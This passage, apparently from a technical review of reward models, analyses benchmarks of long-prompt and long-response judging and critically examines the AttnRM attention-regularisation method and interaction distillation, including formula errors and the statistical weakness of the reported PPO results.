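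Safety questions make up 107 of the roughly 295 pairs at 4K and none at 64K or 128K. Gemini was right on 37.9% of the safety pairs. If its accuracy was the same on the safety pairs at 4K, it must have scored about 69% on the other 4K pairs, and leaving out safety would halve its apparent gain. Qwen2.5-72B scored 73.8% on safety, so the same adjustment makes its gain larger, and its improvement must have another cause.

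How the rejected responses were made may also change with length. Tang and colleagues write that pairs with two responses from one model have contexts of 16K to 128K. There are 500 such pairs, and only about 514 pairs of any kind at those lengths, so almost all the pairs at 4K and 8K would come from two different models. This cannot be exactly right, because half of the 140 safety pairs should come from a single model and only 21 safety items reach 16K. But if it is roughly right, any change between 8K and 16K could reflect the type of pair as much as the length.

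Llama-3.3-70B's results fit attention dilution best. The model accepts 128K tokens, and its score started highest and fell 30 points by 16K. But it scored only 32.8% at 32K, well below chance, so at least some of its decline probably comes from invalid answers. Selene-Mini's score hardly changed, but it was already so close to chance at 4K that it had little room to fall.

### Discriminative models on the same benchmark

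Tang and colleagues tested two discriminative models, which always return a number and so avoid invalid verdicts. Weighted by the number of pairs in each task, the results average about 72% for the Llama-3.1-8B version of Skywork-Reward-V2 and 56% for GRM-Llama3-8B. The best untrained generative model, Qwen2.5-72B, averaged 65.5% across the length groups, below Skywork-Reward-V2 despite being nine times its size.

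Skywork-Reward-V2 ranked 80.5% of the summary pairs correctly, but only 64.6% of the pairs about documents and 59.3% of those about safety. Tang and colleagues do not split these results by length, so the results don't show whether accuracy falls as prompts get longer. A model can also return a valid score without processing the whole prompt. GRM, which is built on Llama 3, would still have returned a score if the software had truncated its longer inputs to fit the context window.

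On the 300 items with two responses to rank, Skywork-Reward-V2 was right only 41.0% of the time. That is too far below 50% to be chance, and invalid output cannot be the reason here, so the model must have tended to favour the response that the automatic metric rated lower. Either the model or the metric may have ranked the responses wrongly. ROUGE-L, for instance, can penalise a good summary for using different words from the reference.

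The results for longer rankings are hard to interpret. Tang and colleagues give chance levels of 16.7% for three responses and 4.2% for four, which are the odds of guessing the entire order. But they define the score as the share of responses in the right position, for which guessing would give 33% and 25%. GRM scored 33.6% and 24.7%, which is well above chance if they scored entire orders but no better than guessing if they scored individual positions.

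### Judging memories of long texts

Newer generative models seem to handle long prompts better. *MemoryRewardBench* (Tang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 language models as judges on 2,400 pairs, with contexts of 8K to 128K tokens. The pairs come from systems that process a long text in chunks and keep a running memory of what matters. The judge receives the original context and two records of how the memory changed, each with its final answer, and picks the better record. Unreadable verdicts count as wrong.

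| Judge | 8K | 16K | 32K | 64K | 128K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70.9 | 79.7 | 78.3 | 73.4 | 68.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6 | 69.0 | 75.4 | 75.3 | 63.3 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 67.8 | 63.6 | 76.7 | 66.8 | 63.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 65.4 | 58.1 | 58.0 | 44.6 | 35.8 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 55.1 | 58.1 | 53.2 | 46.2 | 45.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28.9 | 28.8 | 44.2 | 42.8 | 45.6 |

Claude Opus 4.5 did best at 16K and Qwen2.5-7B improved with length, although the paper describes accuracy as invariably declining. The mix of tasks again changes with length. Pairs in which the rejected memory contains redundant material make up 24% of the items at 8K and 9% at 128K. Claude was right on only 47.8% of these pairs, compared with 91.1% of a related type in which the rejected memory lacks key information. The 8K scores may therefore understate how well some judges handle shorter contexts.

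At 128K tokens, Qwen2.5-72B scored 45.6% here and 80.8% on Long-RewardBench. This 35-point gap, with the same model and length, means the task matters at least as much as the number of tokens.

Tang and colleagues also swapped the order of the two candidates to see whether the judge still preferred the same one. A judge that guessed at random would be consistent half the time, and a judge that always picked the first candidate would never be consistent. Beyond 32K tokens, all the models in this test except GLM-4.5-Air and Qwen2.5-72B were consistent less than half the time. When both candidates had correct answers and differed only in the quality of their memories, judges tended to favour whichever came first. They were much more consistent when only one answer was correct.

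Tang and colleagues also varied how much of the prompt the judges were given. For pairs of long generated texts, they started with only the topic and gradually added constraints from the original instructions. Accuracy rose at first, so the judges did use the prompt, but it peaked with about a quarter of the constraints and then levelled off or fell. The paper also describes a case in which Llama-3.3-70B gave rich description priority over the requirement to place coffee shops on particular floors. Qwen3-14B, a much smaller model, detected when a text broke the constraints.

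### Judging agents that use tools

An AI agent's response can be long because it includes the whole trajectory, meaning every message, tool call and tool output leading to the result. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Agents via Planning*, built 1,171 pairs of trajectories. About 70% of the trajectories are ordinary attempts by various models. The rest contain deliberate faults, such as a dropped constraint or repeated use of a tool that has just failed. Language models labelled the pairs, and two people checked a sample of 291 and agreed well with each other.

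Discriminative models and language-model judges did about equally well overall. The best judge, Qwen-Plus, averaged 70.0%, and the best discriminative model, Inf-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, averaged 69.2%. GPT-5 averaged 68.5%, and the 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 built on Qwen3 averaged 66.5%. Discriminative models scored between 49% and 59% on judging whether an agent had properly refused unsafe requests, compared with 84.8% for GPT-5, though this part of the evaluation has only 51 pairs.

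Wang and colleagues report that accuracy was fairly stable below 4K tokens and dropped sharply above 32K, where several models did worse than guessing. Accuracy fell more steeply for language-model judges than for discriminative models. One likely reason is that the judges receive both trajectories together, which roughly doubles the input, while a discriminative model scores each separately.

There is little evidence above 32K tokens, however. The trajectories average between about 1,200 and 6,500 tokens, depending on the task, and the longest has 29,622. An input can exceed 32K only when it combines two unusually long trajectories, so there cannot be many such inputs.

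Some of the errors look more like learned shortcuts than dilution. When a user changed a request partway through, weaker judges often rewarded the agent for completing the original plan. Judges also tended to overlook a safety violation at the end of a long series of helpful steps. In both cases the decisive text came late, so a preference for recent text cannot explain the mistakes. Wang and colleagues suggest that judges reward successful tool calls whether or not they fit the updated request.

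### Long responses

Long-form RewardBench tests long responses rather than long prompts. Its chosen responses average 3,208 tokens and its rejected ones 2,741. Huang and colleagues collected responses from more than 15 language models to prompts in five areas. For maths, the chosen response is correct and the rejected one is wrong. In the other areas, GPT-4o wrote scoring criteria for each prompt and graded the responses, and Gemini 2.5 Pro confirmed that the chosen response was better than three rejected ones. A reward model must rank the chosen response above all three, so guessing gives 25% accuracy in these areas and 50% in maths.

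| Reward model | Overall | Questions | Questions with retrieved text | Chat | Writing | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (3B) | 74.9 | 87.5 | 57.3 | 72.8 | 78.6 | 78.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 74.6 | 58.0 | 70.6 | 80.5 | 78.1 | 78.4 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 74.4 | 57.1 | 71.9 | 75.4 | 79.4 | 80.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 73.6 | 58.0 | 60.4 | 72.5 | 72.2 | 90.2 |
| Inf-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 72.7 | 60.2 | 77.0 | 76.4 | 79.7 | 69.2 |

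Skywork-Reward-V2 and Inf-ORM are discriminative, and the others are generative. The 3-billion-parameter Skywork model leads only because it scores 87.5% on general questions, where almost every other model scores between 46% and 61%. With a more typical 58%, the Skywork model would average about 71%. Huang and colleagues do not explain why its score on general questions is so much higher. Gemini 2.5 Flash benefits in maths from reasoning through the problem before it gives a judgment.

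The best reward models lose little or nothing on long responses compared with their scores on RewardBench 2, where Skywork-Reward-V2 scored 74.9%, GPT-4.1 72.3% and Claude Opus 4 76.5%. Huang and colleagues conclude that reward models do much worse on long responses than on general ones. Their comparison with the original RewardBench, where Inf-ORM scored 95.1%, supports this, but that benchmark uses pairs of responses, which makes a correct guess more likely.

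A preference for longer responses may also help them on this benchmark, because the chosen responses are longer on average in all five areas, by 44% for general questions and 55% for questions with retrieved text. Huang and colleagues do not report how often the longest response is the chosen one.

Generative models did much worse when they had to grade each response separately instead of choosing the best one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell from 69.2% to 36.7%, and GPT-4o from 60.9% to 41.1%. The models often gave two responses the same grade, and any tie between the chosen response and a rejected one counted as an error. As with invalid verdicts, these scores partly reflect how a model reports its judgment.

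### Errors at different positions in a response

To separate the effects of length and position, Huang and colleagues inserted errors into otherwise similar responses. They took 100 prompts and had Gemini 2.5 write responses of eight lengths, from 1K to 8K tokens. They created 7,200 pairs by putting false or harmful statements in the rejected version and correct or harmless counterparts at the same places in the chosen version. They tested a discriminative model, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, and a generative one, GPT-4o.

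GPT-4o was most accurate on responses of 1K to 2K tokens and generally did worse on longer ones. It also missed more errors in the middle of a response than at either end, as the language models did in the tests of positional preference. The discriminative model was less sensitive to length, but it detected errors near the end more often than errors near the beginning.

Huang and colleagues suggest that the discriminative model attends most to the latter half of its input because its training pairs share a prompt and differ only in the response, but they did not measure its attention. Their explanation could account for why the model would attend more to the response than to the prompt. It accounts less well for why the model would attend more to the end of a response than to its start, since ordinary preference pairs can differ from the first word of the response.

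The discriminative model's stability with length does not rule out dilution. Huang and colleagues inserted one error for every 1,000 tokens, so the longest responses contained eight times as many errors as the shortest. The ratio of relevant to irrelevant text stayed constant, so dilution should hardly increase with length. GPT-4o's decline is more striking because the longer responses contained more errors for it to find. Repeating the test with a single error at every length would show whether dilution matters.

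Huang and colleagues also trained reward models on responses of different lengths, using 30,000 new preference pairs in four length groups. The discriminative models performed about equally well whichever group they trained on, while the generative ones tended to do better after training on longer responses. This suggests that discriminative models can transfer what they learn from short responses to longer ones.

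These experiments don't show whether a long response makes a reward model neglect the prompt. A false or harmful statement is usually wrong whatever the user asked, so a model can detect it from the response alone. A more direct test would be to insert a statement that is acceptable under one prompt but not another, then lengthen the response around it.

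## Does training a reward model to attend to relevant prompt segments help?

Training a reward model to attend to relevant prompt segments probably helps, at least compared with ordinary preference training. Dou and colleagues' method, AttnRM, adds training loss terms that favour attention to the parts of the prompt that matter for judging the response. A policy trained with AttnRM beat one trained with a standard reward model in about two thirds of the comparisons that weren't ties. But the results don't show that AttnRM is better than earlier methods that don't target attention, or that choosing the relevant segments works better than raising attention to the whole prompt.

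### Marking the relevant segments

Dou and colleagues mark relevant text with the same procedure they used to locate it in HH-RLHF. A language model judges the relevance of each tenth of the prompt separately, writing out its reasoning before answering yes or no. In the laptop conversation, the model should answer yes for the segment where the user mentions work and browsing the web, and no for a segment about keyboards and battery life.

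GPT-4o marks the prompts in the main version, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct marks them in a cheaper one. Marking takes ten queries per prompt but happens only once, before training, and the finished reward model doesn't need the marker.

Dou and colleagues focus on training prompts of more than 300 tokens, which gives segments of at least 30 tokens. They don't explain whether they apply the extra loss terms to all the tokens in shorter prompts or omit those terms.

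### Two extra terms in the loss

Let $c$ be the set of tokens in the relevant segments, and let $a_i^l$ be the readout token's attention logit for token $i$ in layer $l$. Averaging over the $L$ layers gives one value per token, and averaging over the tokens gives the attention strength $Z$:

$$\bar a_i = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} a_i^l, \qquad Z = \frac{1}{|c|}\sum_{i \in c} \bar a_i$$

Raising $Z$ alone could produce a few tokens with very high logits. Dou and colleagues observed this and suspected that such tokens were useful only on the training set. They therefore penalise disparity, which is apparently meant to be the standard deviation across the relevant tokens:

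$$J = \sqrt{\frac{1}{|c|}\sum_{i \in c} (\bar a_i - Z)^2}$$

The full loss for a preference pair adds both terms to the Bradley-Terry loss. The subscripts $w$ and $l$ refer to the chosen and rejected responses:

$$-\log\sigma(r_w - r_l) \;-\; \frac{\beta}{2}(Z_w + Z_l) \;+\; \frac{\gamma}{2}(J_w + J_l)$$

The default settings are $\beta = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 0.2$.

Suppose a relevant segment has 30 tokens whose averaged logits are all 1, and the same holds for both responses. Then $Z = 1$ and $J = 0$, and the attention terms lower the loss by 0.5. There are two simple ways to double $Z$:

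| Change | $Z$ | $J$ | Reduction in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Every token's logit rises to 2 | 2 | 0 | 1.00 |
| One token's logit rises to 31 | 2 | 5.39 | −0.08 |

The penalty makes the second way worse than no change. Raising one token's attention above that of $n-1$ equal ones lowers the loss only if $\beta > \gamma\sqrt{n-1}$. At the default settings, this holds for segments of up to seven tokens, so the penalty prevents attention from collapsing onto one word in segments of 30 tokens or more.

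Adding 1 to the attention logit of every token in the segment multiplies the segment's attention by about 2.7 relative to all other tokens. A segment that had 3% of the readout token's attention would then have 7.8%.

AttnRM's extra terms affect only the readout token's direct attention to the prompt. Prompt information can also reach the readout token through the response tokens, but AttnRM doesn't directly train that route.

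### Three problems with the published formulas

The paper leaves some doubt about what Dou and colleagues optimised. They define attention as a logit, as noted above, but describe it in the text as softmax attention.

If it is a logit, the model can raise $Z$ without changing where it attends. If every logit rises by 1, including those of the start token and the separator, $Z$ rises by 1 but the attention weights stay the same. Logits also have no upper limit, so the term could keep pushing them up throughout training.

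If it is an attention weight, this trick fails because the weights sum to 1, but the term becomes very small. With 90 relevant tokens, their average weight cannot exceed 1/90, or 0.011, even if they receive all the attention. At $\beta = 0.5$, the term could then lower the loss by at most 0.006, while the Bradley-Terry loss is typically around 0.6. The default setting therefore makes more sense for logits.

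The second problem is in the formula for disparity. As printed, it subtracts $Z$, which is an average over layers, from each token's *sum* over layers. With 32 layers, the formula becomes

$$J = \sqrt{32^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\bar a_i) + 31^2 Z^2}$$

It would therefore penalise the level of attention as well as its unevenness. For perfectly even attention, $J$ would be 31 times the size of $Z$. If $Z$ is positive, the penalty at the default settings would be $0.2 \times 31 = 6.2$ per unit of $Z$, compared with a benefit of 0.5, so training would push the mean logit towards zero instead of raising it. The formula given earlier avoids this conflict by using the average in both places.

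Third, the training algorithm in the appendix has the wrong sign. It subtracts the gradient of an expression that includes $+Z$ and $-J$, which would lower attention to the relevant segments and make it less even. If the remaining term is the log-probability defined in the main text, the update would also teach the model to prefer rejected responses. If that term is the usual loss, the model would learn the preferences correctly, and only the attention terms would be reversed.

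These are most likely slips in writing up the method, because attention to the prompt rose. On about 100 examples from RMB, AttnRM gave the last fifth of the prompt 10.8% of its attention, averaged over the layers, compared with 3.5% for the standard model. Attention to the other fifths rose too, by 1.5 to 4.3 percentage points. A uniform shift in the logits could not have caused these increases. But the code could still contain both the sum and the reversed sign. The two errors would then partly offset each other, and training would raise a positive mean logit while making attention less even.

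Attention increased most at the end of the prompt, where relevant text is most common in HH-RLHF. But the maps average attention by position, so they cannot show whether it moved to the relevant text within each prompt.

### Results after PPO

Dou and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on conversations or on Reddit summaries and trained reward models from the same base model. They used PPO to train a policy with each reward model. GPT-4o compared the policies' responses to 100 test prompts per task, with the responses in random order.

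The table shows AttnRM's wins and losses, excluding ties. The number in brackets, from a two-sided sign test, is the probability of a split at least this uneven if the two policies were equally good.

| Opponent | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned starting model | 68–19 (<0.001) | 38–25 (0.13) | 91–4 (<0.001) |
| DPO | 54–17 (<0.001) | 45–26 (0.03) | 81–6 (<0.001) |
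| Standard reward model | 36–20 (0.04) | 38–22 (0.05) | 62–29 (<0.001) |
| Standard model with drift penalty | 31–23 (0.34) | 32–23 (0.28) | 59–27 (<0.001) |
| WARM | 29–18 (0.14) | 24–18 (0.44) | 47–42 (0.67) |
| LSAM | 33–21 (0.13) | 19–14 (0.49) | 50–42 (0.47) |

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. WARM and LSAM are methods for making reward models more robust.

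AttnRM has more wins than losses in every cell, but many of the differences are small for 100 prompts. The 38–22 result on helpfulness is borderline, since two equally good policies would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in twenty. They would produce one at least as uneven as 19–14 about half the time. If the true win rate against LSAM on helpfulness, excluding ties, were 58%, as in this sample, an 80% chance of detecting the difference would require about 1,000 prompts, because two thirds of the comparisons were ties.

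Across the three tasks combined, AttnRM beat the standard reward model 136–71, which is very unlikely to be chance. It also beat WARM 100–78 and LSAM 102–77, but neither difference is statistically significant at the 5% level.

The test accounts only for random variation in which prompts were drawn. PPO can also produce different policies with different random seeds, and Dou and colleagues report a single result for each comparison. Repeating the training with several seeds would show whether the advantage comes from the method or from a lucky run.

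The penalty on drift from the starting model also affects the comparison. Dou and colleagues appear to have trained the ordinary baseline without it, since the table lists the penalty separately. Once the baseline had the penalty, AttnRM's advantage was no longer significant in dialogue but remained on summaries.

After seeing the strong results on summaries, Dou and colleagues explained them by noting that this task requires a reward model to pay more attention to the prompt. The comparison with the standard model fits this explanation, but the near ties with WARM and LSAM fit it less well because neither method directs attention to the prompt.

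### How WARM and LSAM work

Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024), in *WARM*, fine-tune several reward models from the same pretrained model and average their weights. This works because models with the same pretraining tend to still perform well when their weights are interpolated linearly. The averaged model takes no more compute to run than any one of the originals. In summarisation experiments, Ramé and colleagues report that a policy trained with WARM had a 79.4% win rate against one trained with a single reward model.

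Dou and colleagues describe WARM as averaging the rewards of several models in their main text, but as averaging the models' parameters in their appendix. These are different methods, and it's not certain which one they compared AttnRM with.

LSAM deals with noisy labels. In *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) train ten reward models on the same data in different orders. For each preference pair, they average the gap between the chosen and rejected scores across the ten models to get $\hat\mu$. They then train a final reward model towards a preference probability of $\sigma(\hat\mu)$ instead of 1.

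In one HH-RLHF pair, a user asks how to study for a test efficiently. The chosen response is "That's a tough one." and the rejected one gives a paragraph of sensible advice. The ten models score the chosen response 5.86 lower on average, so its target probability becomes 0.003, which effectively reverses the label. The models also scored the chosen response lower on average in about a quarter of the HH-RLHF training pairs. In the group of validation pairs where it trailed by the most, GPT-4 agreed with the original label only 16% of the time.

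LSAM, which only adjusts labels, improved summaries about as much as AttnRM did. Wang and colleagues report 64 wins and 28 losses for LSAM against a standard reward model on summaries from the training domain, compared with 62 and 29 for AttnRM. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because Wang and colleagues used Llama-2-7B, with a different version of GPT-4 as the judge. But the similar gains make AttnRM's result on summaries weak evidence that attention was the standard model's main problem.

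The two approaches can be combined. AttnRM with WARM beat WARM alone 44–27 on harmlessness, 26–17 on helpfulness and 53–34 on summaries. AttnRM with LSAM beat LSAM alone 31–22 on harmlessness, 33–22 on helpfulness and 57–33 on summaries. Only the last of these six results is significant on its own, although all six favor adding AttnRM.

### Accuracy on unfamiliar data

Dou and colleagues also took reward models trained on HH-RLHF and tested them on preference pairs from other sources. These were WebGPT, which contains answers to general questions; SHP, which comes from Stanford; and RMB, the benchmark they used for the attention maps.

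| Reward model | WebGPT | SHP | RMB, helpful | RMB, harmless | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 60.21% | 52.05% | 56.24% | 66.68% | 58.80% |
| LSAM | 60.79% | 52.94% | 57.41% | 67.92% | 59.77% |
| WARM | 62.55% | 53.19% | 57.03% | 67.41% | 60.05% |
| AttnRM | 62.59% | 53.97% | 58.08% | 68.31% | 60.74% |
| AttnRM with WARM | 62.82% | 54.17% | 58.20% | 68.42% | 60.90% |

AttnRM did better than the standard model on all four tests, but only by 1.9 points on average. It still ranked almost two in five pairs wrongly, and on SHP it was just four points above chance.

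AttnRM leads WARM by 0.7 points, but by only 0.04 on WebGPT. WARM added 1.25 points to the standard model and AttnRM added 1.94, but together they added 2.11. If attention to the prompt and robustness to noise were separate problems, the combined gain should have been closer to 3.2 points. The two methods may correct many of the same errors.

The policies trained with AttnRM also did better on unfamiliar prompts. They beat policies trained with the standard reward model 44–21 on SafeRLHF, 27–17 on Oasst1 and 31–20 on Alpaca Farm. Assuming 100 prompts for each comparison, only the SafeRLHF result is significant by itself.

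None of these tests measures prompt neglect directly. Dou and colleagues found problems in the standard model with two behavioural tests. One deleted most of the prompt, and the other used the RPR pairs, on which the model switched its preference correctly in only 19% of cases. They report neither test for AttnRM. The only comparable evidence is the two rewritten prompts, on which AttnRM scored the unsuitable responses 1.57 and 1.41. If AttnRM switched its preference correctly on half of the RPR pairs, that would be much better evidence that it uses the prompt than a two-point gain on ordinary pairs.

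### What each part contributes

The ablations remove one part of AttnRM at a time and compare the resulting policy with the standard one. Each row combines 100 harmlessness and 100 helpfulness prompts, first from HH-RLHF and then from other datasets.

| Version of AttnRM | HH-RLHF, wins–losses | Win rate | Other data, wins–losses | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the strength term | 47–39 | 54.7% | 46–39 | 54.1% |
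| Without the disparity term | 55–43 | 56.1% | 70–43 | 61.9% |
| Without marked segments | 42–31 | 57.5% | 54–32 | 62.8% |
| Segments marked by Llama | 57–34 | 62.6% | 49–29 | 62.8% |
| Segments marked by GPT-4o | 74–42 | 63.8% | 71–38 | 65.1% |

The strength term seems to matter most. Without it, AttnRM beat the standard model 93–78 (54%) over both sets of prompts, a difference that could easily be chance. The full method won 145–80 (64%). The gap between the two win rates is about twice its standard error.

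The evidence that marking relevant segments helps is weaker. The version without marked segments raises attention to every token in the prompt, and it still beat the standard model 96–63. Its win rate was 60%, compared with 64% for the full method, a difference well within sampling error. On the other datasets, Llama's marks made no difference to the win rate. Win rates exclude ties, which were more common without marked segments. Wins minus losses came to 65 for the full method and 33 without marked segments, but that difference is still only about 1.6 standard errors.

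Dou and colleagues did not run the stricter test of marking the same number of segments at random. If random marks worked as well as GPT-4o's, the benefit would come from attending more to the prompt or from the extra terms restraining training, rather than from attending to relevant text.

They varied the two coefficients, $\beta$ from 0.01 to 2 and $\gamma$ from 0.01 to 1. The win rate stayed between 55% and 65%, which supports their claim that the method is not very sensitive to its settings. The default values gave the highest win rate in every sweep. If they were chosen using these prompts, the reported results are slightly too favourable.

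The accompanying text is less consistent with the chart. It warns that a very large $\beta$ makes the policy worse than the standard one because the reward model then gives too little weight to response quality. That risk is plausible, but the policy wins more often than it loses at every setting in the chart.

### GPT-4o as marker and judge

GPT-4o marks the relevant segments and later judges the policies, so a reward model trained on its marks might lead to responses that GPT-4o in particular rates highly. But the version with Llama's marks still won 62.6% and 62.8% of decided comparisons, so most of the advantage doesn't depend on GPT-4o having both roles.

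The judging instructions are a bigger concern. For both dialogue and summaries, GPT-4o must first assess the responses' "potential harm" and consider negative effects on the user and society, and then choose the better response. This is reasonable for comparing answers to dangerous requests but odd for comparing summaries of a Reddit post, because a summary can invent a detail without harming anyone. The results on summaries might therefore not measure faithfulness to the post, the quality that attention to the prompt should improve.

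Dou and colleagues cite earlier work that found close agreement between GPT-4o and human judges, but they report no human comparison themselves. Wang and colleagues had people repeat their evaluation of LSAM and found high agreement with GPT-4. LSAM beat the standard model 69–7 on harmlessness, but its win rate was only 56.3% on MT-bench, a set of open-ended questions. AttnRM could show a similar drop on a broader benchmark.

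### Larger models and longer prompts

All the AttnRM experiments use Llama-3.1-8B, which Dou and colleagues attribute to limited computing resources. They say the results hold across many datasets and benchmarks, but that doesn't show whether they would hold for another model. A larger reward model, or one trained on better data, might already use the prompt well enough to gain little from AttnRM. Mistral RM already ranked about 75% of the RPR pairs correctly before any special training.

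The experiments also don't test dilution at the lengths where it should be most severe. HH-RLHF conversations and Reddit posts are usually hundreds of tokens long, not tens of thousands. At these shorter lengths, AttnRM mainly shifts attention away from the start token and the separator.

The method might need changes to work on long documents. If a 30,000-token contract is split into ten equal segments, each has 3,000 tokens. Suppose the ranking depends on the notice period, which is stated in a 20-token clause. GPT-4o would mark the whole segment containing that clause as relevant, and the disparity term would then favour spreading attention evenly over the segment. If the reward model did this, the clause would get less than 1% of the segment's attention.

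Smaller segments would reduce this problem but multiply the compute needed for marking. Marking the contract in 30-token segments would take 1,000 queries, each including the full document. A marker that quoted the relevant sentences in a single answer would use less compute, but Dou and colleagues did not try one.

### Related evidence and a successor

Experiments on language models provide some independent evidence that attention to relevant text affects the output. *Lost in the Context* only correlates the two before training, but *Focus Directions Make Your Language Models Pay More Attention to Relevant Contexts* (2025) changes attention directly. It selects 20 attention heads that tend to attend to relevant passages and alters how much attention they give to the passage that contains the answer. Increasing that attention raised the share of exactly correct answers to as much as 91.6%,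 above the 84.7% the unmodified model achieved when given only the relevant document. Decreasing it lowered the share to as little as 32.0%.

This supports AttnRM's premise, but the intervention acts on only 20 heads chosen for their role, whereas AttnRM's strength term averages over every layer. Averaging this broadly could add noise to the score by pushing heads to attend to the prompt when doing so isn't useful. Applying the strength term only to heads that already find relevant text might work better, but that would need testing in a reward model.

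No independent group seems to have published a replication of AttnRM. The closest successor is *DARM* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which shares six authors with AttnRM. *DARM* attributes prompt neglect to preference pairs in which response quality depends only weakly on the prompt, so the reward model learns that it can ignore the prompt.

Their remedy, DARM, acts on the score instead of the attention weights. It adds a term that increases the conditional mutual information between the prompt and the reward given the response, which measures how much the prompt reveals about the score once the response is known. It is zero when each response gets the same score under every prompt. Liu and colleagues report that DARM scores more accurately than strong baselines on both familiar and unfamiliar data, and that it leads to better aligned policies after RLHF.

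Targeting the score avoids the question of whether attention weights reflect influence, because the prompt can affect the score by any route. But increasing the prompt's effect on the score doesn't guarantee better rankings. A reward model could increase it by adding 3 points to the score of every response to one prompt and subtracting 3 from the score of every response to another, which would leave the ranking of responses to each prompt unchanged.

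## Does attention in both directions help?

Attention in both directions may help a reward model, but the experiments so far don't isolate its effect. Interaction distillation trains an ordinary reward model to imitate a smaller network whose tokens attend both backwards and forwards. Policies trained with the resulting model beat policies trained with a standard one in about 63% of the comparisons that weren't ties. But the gain in accuracy disappeared when the smaller network kept its two-way attention and skipped one stage of its training, so two-way attention alone can't explain the gain.

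### What the causal mask removes

*Mitigating Attention Hacking in Preference-Based Reward Modeling via Interaction Distillation* (Zang, Ning and colleagues, 2025), a version of Zang's paper under a different title, attributes what it calls "attention hacking" to the causal mask and to the reward model processing each response separately. The evidence for this diagnosis is a set of wrong rankings on fixed test data, with no policy exploiting the reward model, even though the name suggests reward hacking.

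The mask blocks attention to later tokens, not to preceding ones as the paper claims. For a 300-token prompt and a 75-token response, full attention would connect 140,625 ordered token pairs, and the mask removes 70,125 of them. Of the missing connections, 64% run from prompt tokens to later prompt tokens, 32% from the prompt to the response, and 4% from response tokens to later response tokens. Every response token can still attend to the whole prompt, and the readout token loses no connections.

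One-way attention therefore mainly limits the prompt's hidden states. In the laptop conversation, the user's remark about work and browsing comes before the final request, so without two-way attention the remark's hidden states cannot reflect what the request makes important. The network can still combine the two later, because the response tokens can attend to both.

Skywork-Reward-V2 has a causal mask and still did well on both ordinary and long-form benchmarks, so the mask is not a severe handicap there.

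Two-way attention could make dilution worse, because it would weaken the relay through the tokens just after "Shipped". With the mask, "Shipped" gets 0.75 of the attention from one of these tokens, assuming 50 competitors and a logit gap of 5. Without the mask, that token attends to the whole input, and with 10,000 competitors the share falls to 0.015.

The causal mask also saves computation. Since the prompt's hidden states don't depend on the response, a causal reward model can compute them once and reuse them for every response. A model with two-way attention has to process the prompt again for each response, which takes a lot of computation when the prompt is a long document.

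### The teacher and the four blocks

The smaller network, called the teacher, is DeBERTa-large. It belongs to the BERT family of encoders, which are transformers without a causal mask. Zang and colleagues fine-tuned it on SNLI rather than on preference data. SNLI is a dataset of short sentence pairs in which one sentence entails the other, contradicts it or does neither.

The teacher reads the chosen sequence followed by the rejected one. Each sequence contains the prompt, so the customer's complaint about order #123 appears twice. The teacher's attention map then divides into four blocks, where $w$ stands for the chosen sequence and $l$ for the rejected one:

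| Block | Attention from | Attention to | Available in a standard reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| $A_{ww}$ | Chosen | Chosen | Earlier tokens only |
| $A_{ll}$ | Rejected | Rejected | Earlier tokens only |
| $A_{wl}$ | Chosen | Rejected | None |
| $A_{lw}$ | Rejected | Chosen | None |

The reward model still processes the two sequences separately and with its mask. During training, though, Zang and colleagues take the queries and keys from both passes and calculate the attention that would result without the mask or the separation:

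$$S_{ww} = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q_w K_w^{\top}}{\sqrt d}\right), \qquad S_{wl} = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q_w K_l^{\top}}{\sqrt d}\right)$$

The other two simulated maps, $S_{ll}$ and $S_{lw}$, follow the same pattern. The distillation loss measures the distance between each simulated map and the teacher's. With $n_w$ and $n_l$ as the sequence lengths, the loss for one layer is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ID}} = \frac14\left(\frac{\lVert A_{ww}-S_{ww}\rVert_2}{n_w} + \frac{\lVert A_{ll}-S_{ll}\rVert_2}{n_l} + \frac{\lVert A_{wl}-S_{wl}\rVert_2}{n_w} + \frac{\lVert A_{lw}-S_{lw}\rVert_2}{n_l}\right)$$

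Training minimises the Bradley-Terry loss plus $\eta\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ID}}$. The method worked best with $\eta$ at 0.8 or 1, and results were stable between 0.4 and 1. By default, $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ID}}$ compares only the last layer of each network. Zang and colleagues tried comparing up to 24 layers, but the last layer alone gave the best results.

As printed, the two sets of maps can't match exactly. The teacher applies one softmax across both sequences, so a token might give 0.7 of its attention to its own sequence and 0.3 to the other. The simulation applies a separate softmax to each block, so the same token's attention weights sum to 1 in each block. The reward model can learn which tokens matter within a block, but not how the teacher divides its attention between the two sequences.

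### How the simulated maps can affect a score

The reward model never uses the simulated maps to compute a score. After training, it runs as before, with its causal mask and one response at a time, so the distillation loss can help only by changing the queries, keys and hidden states that the model computes.

In the last layer, only the readout token's attention, one row of the map in a 375-token sequence, directly affects the score, because the linear head discards every other token's output. The readout token can attend to the whole sequence even with the mask, so for this row the method resembles AttnRM, except that the target comes from the teacher instead of from marked segments. The other 374 rows can affect the score indirectly, because they share query and key matrices with the readout token and their gradients change the layers below.

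The connection between the two responses is harder to use, because during PPO the reward model scores each of the policy's replies on its own. Even if training has linked "expedited" in one reply to "wait" in the other, there is no second reply to attend to. The training might still produce useful features. To match the teacher, the hidden state for "wait" may have to represent that the company is refusing to act, and this could lower the curt reply's score even when there is no other reply to compare it with.

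With a 300-token prompt and 75-token responses, 64% of the entries in the cross-sequence map connect the two copies of the prompt, and only 4% connect one response to the other.

### Different tokenizers and long inputs

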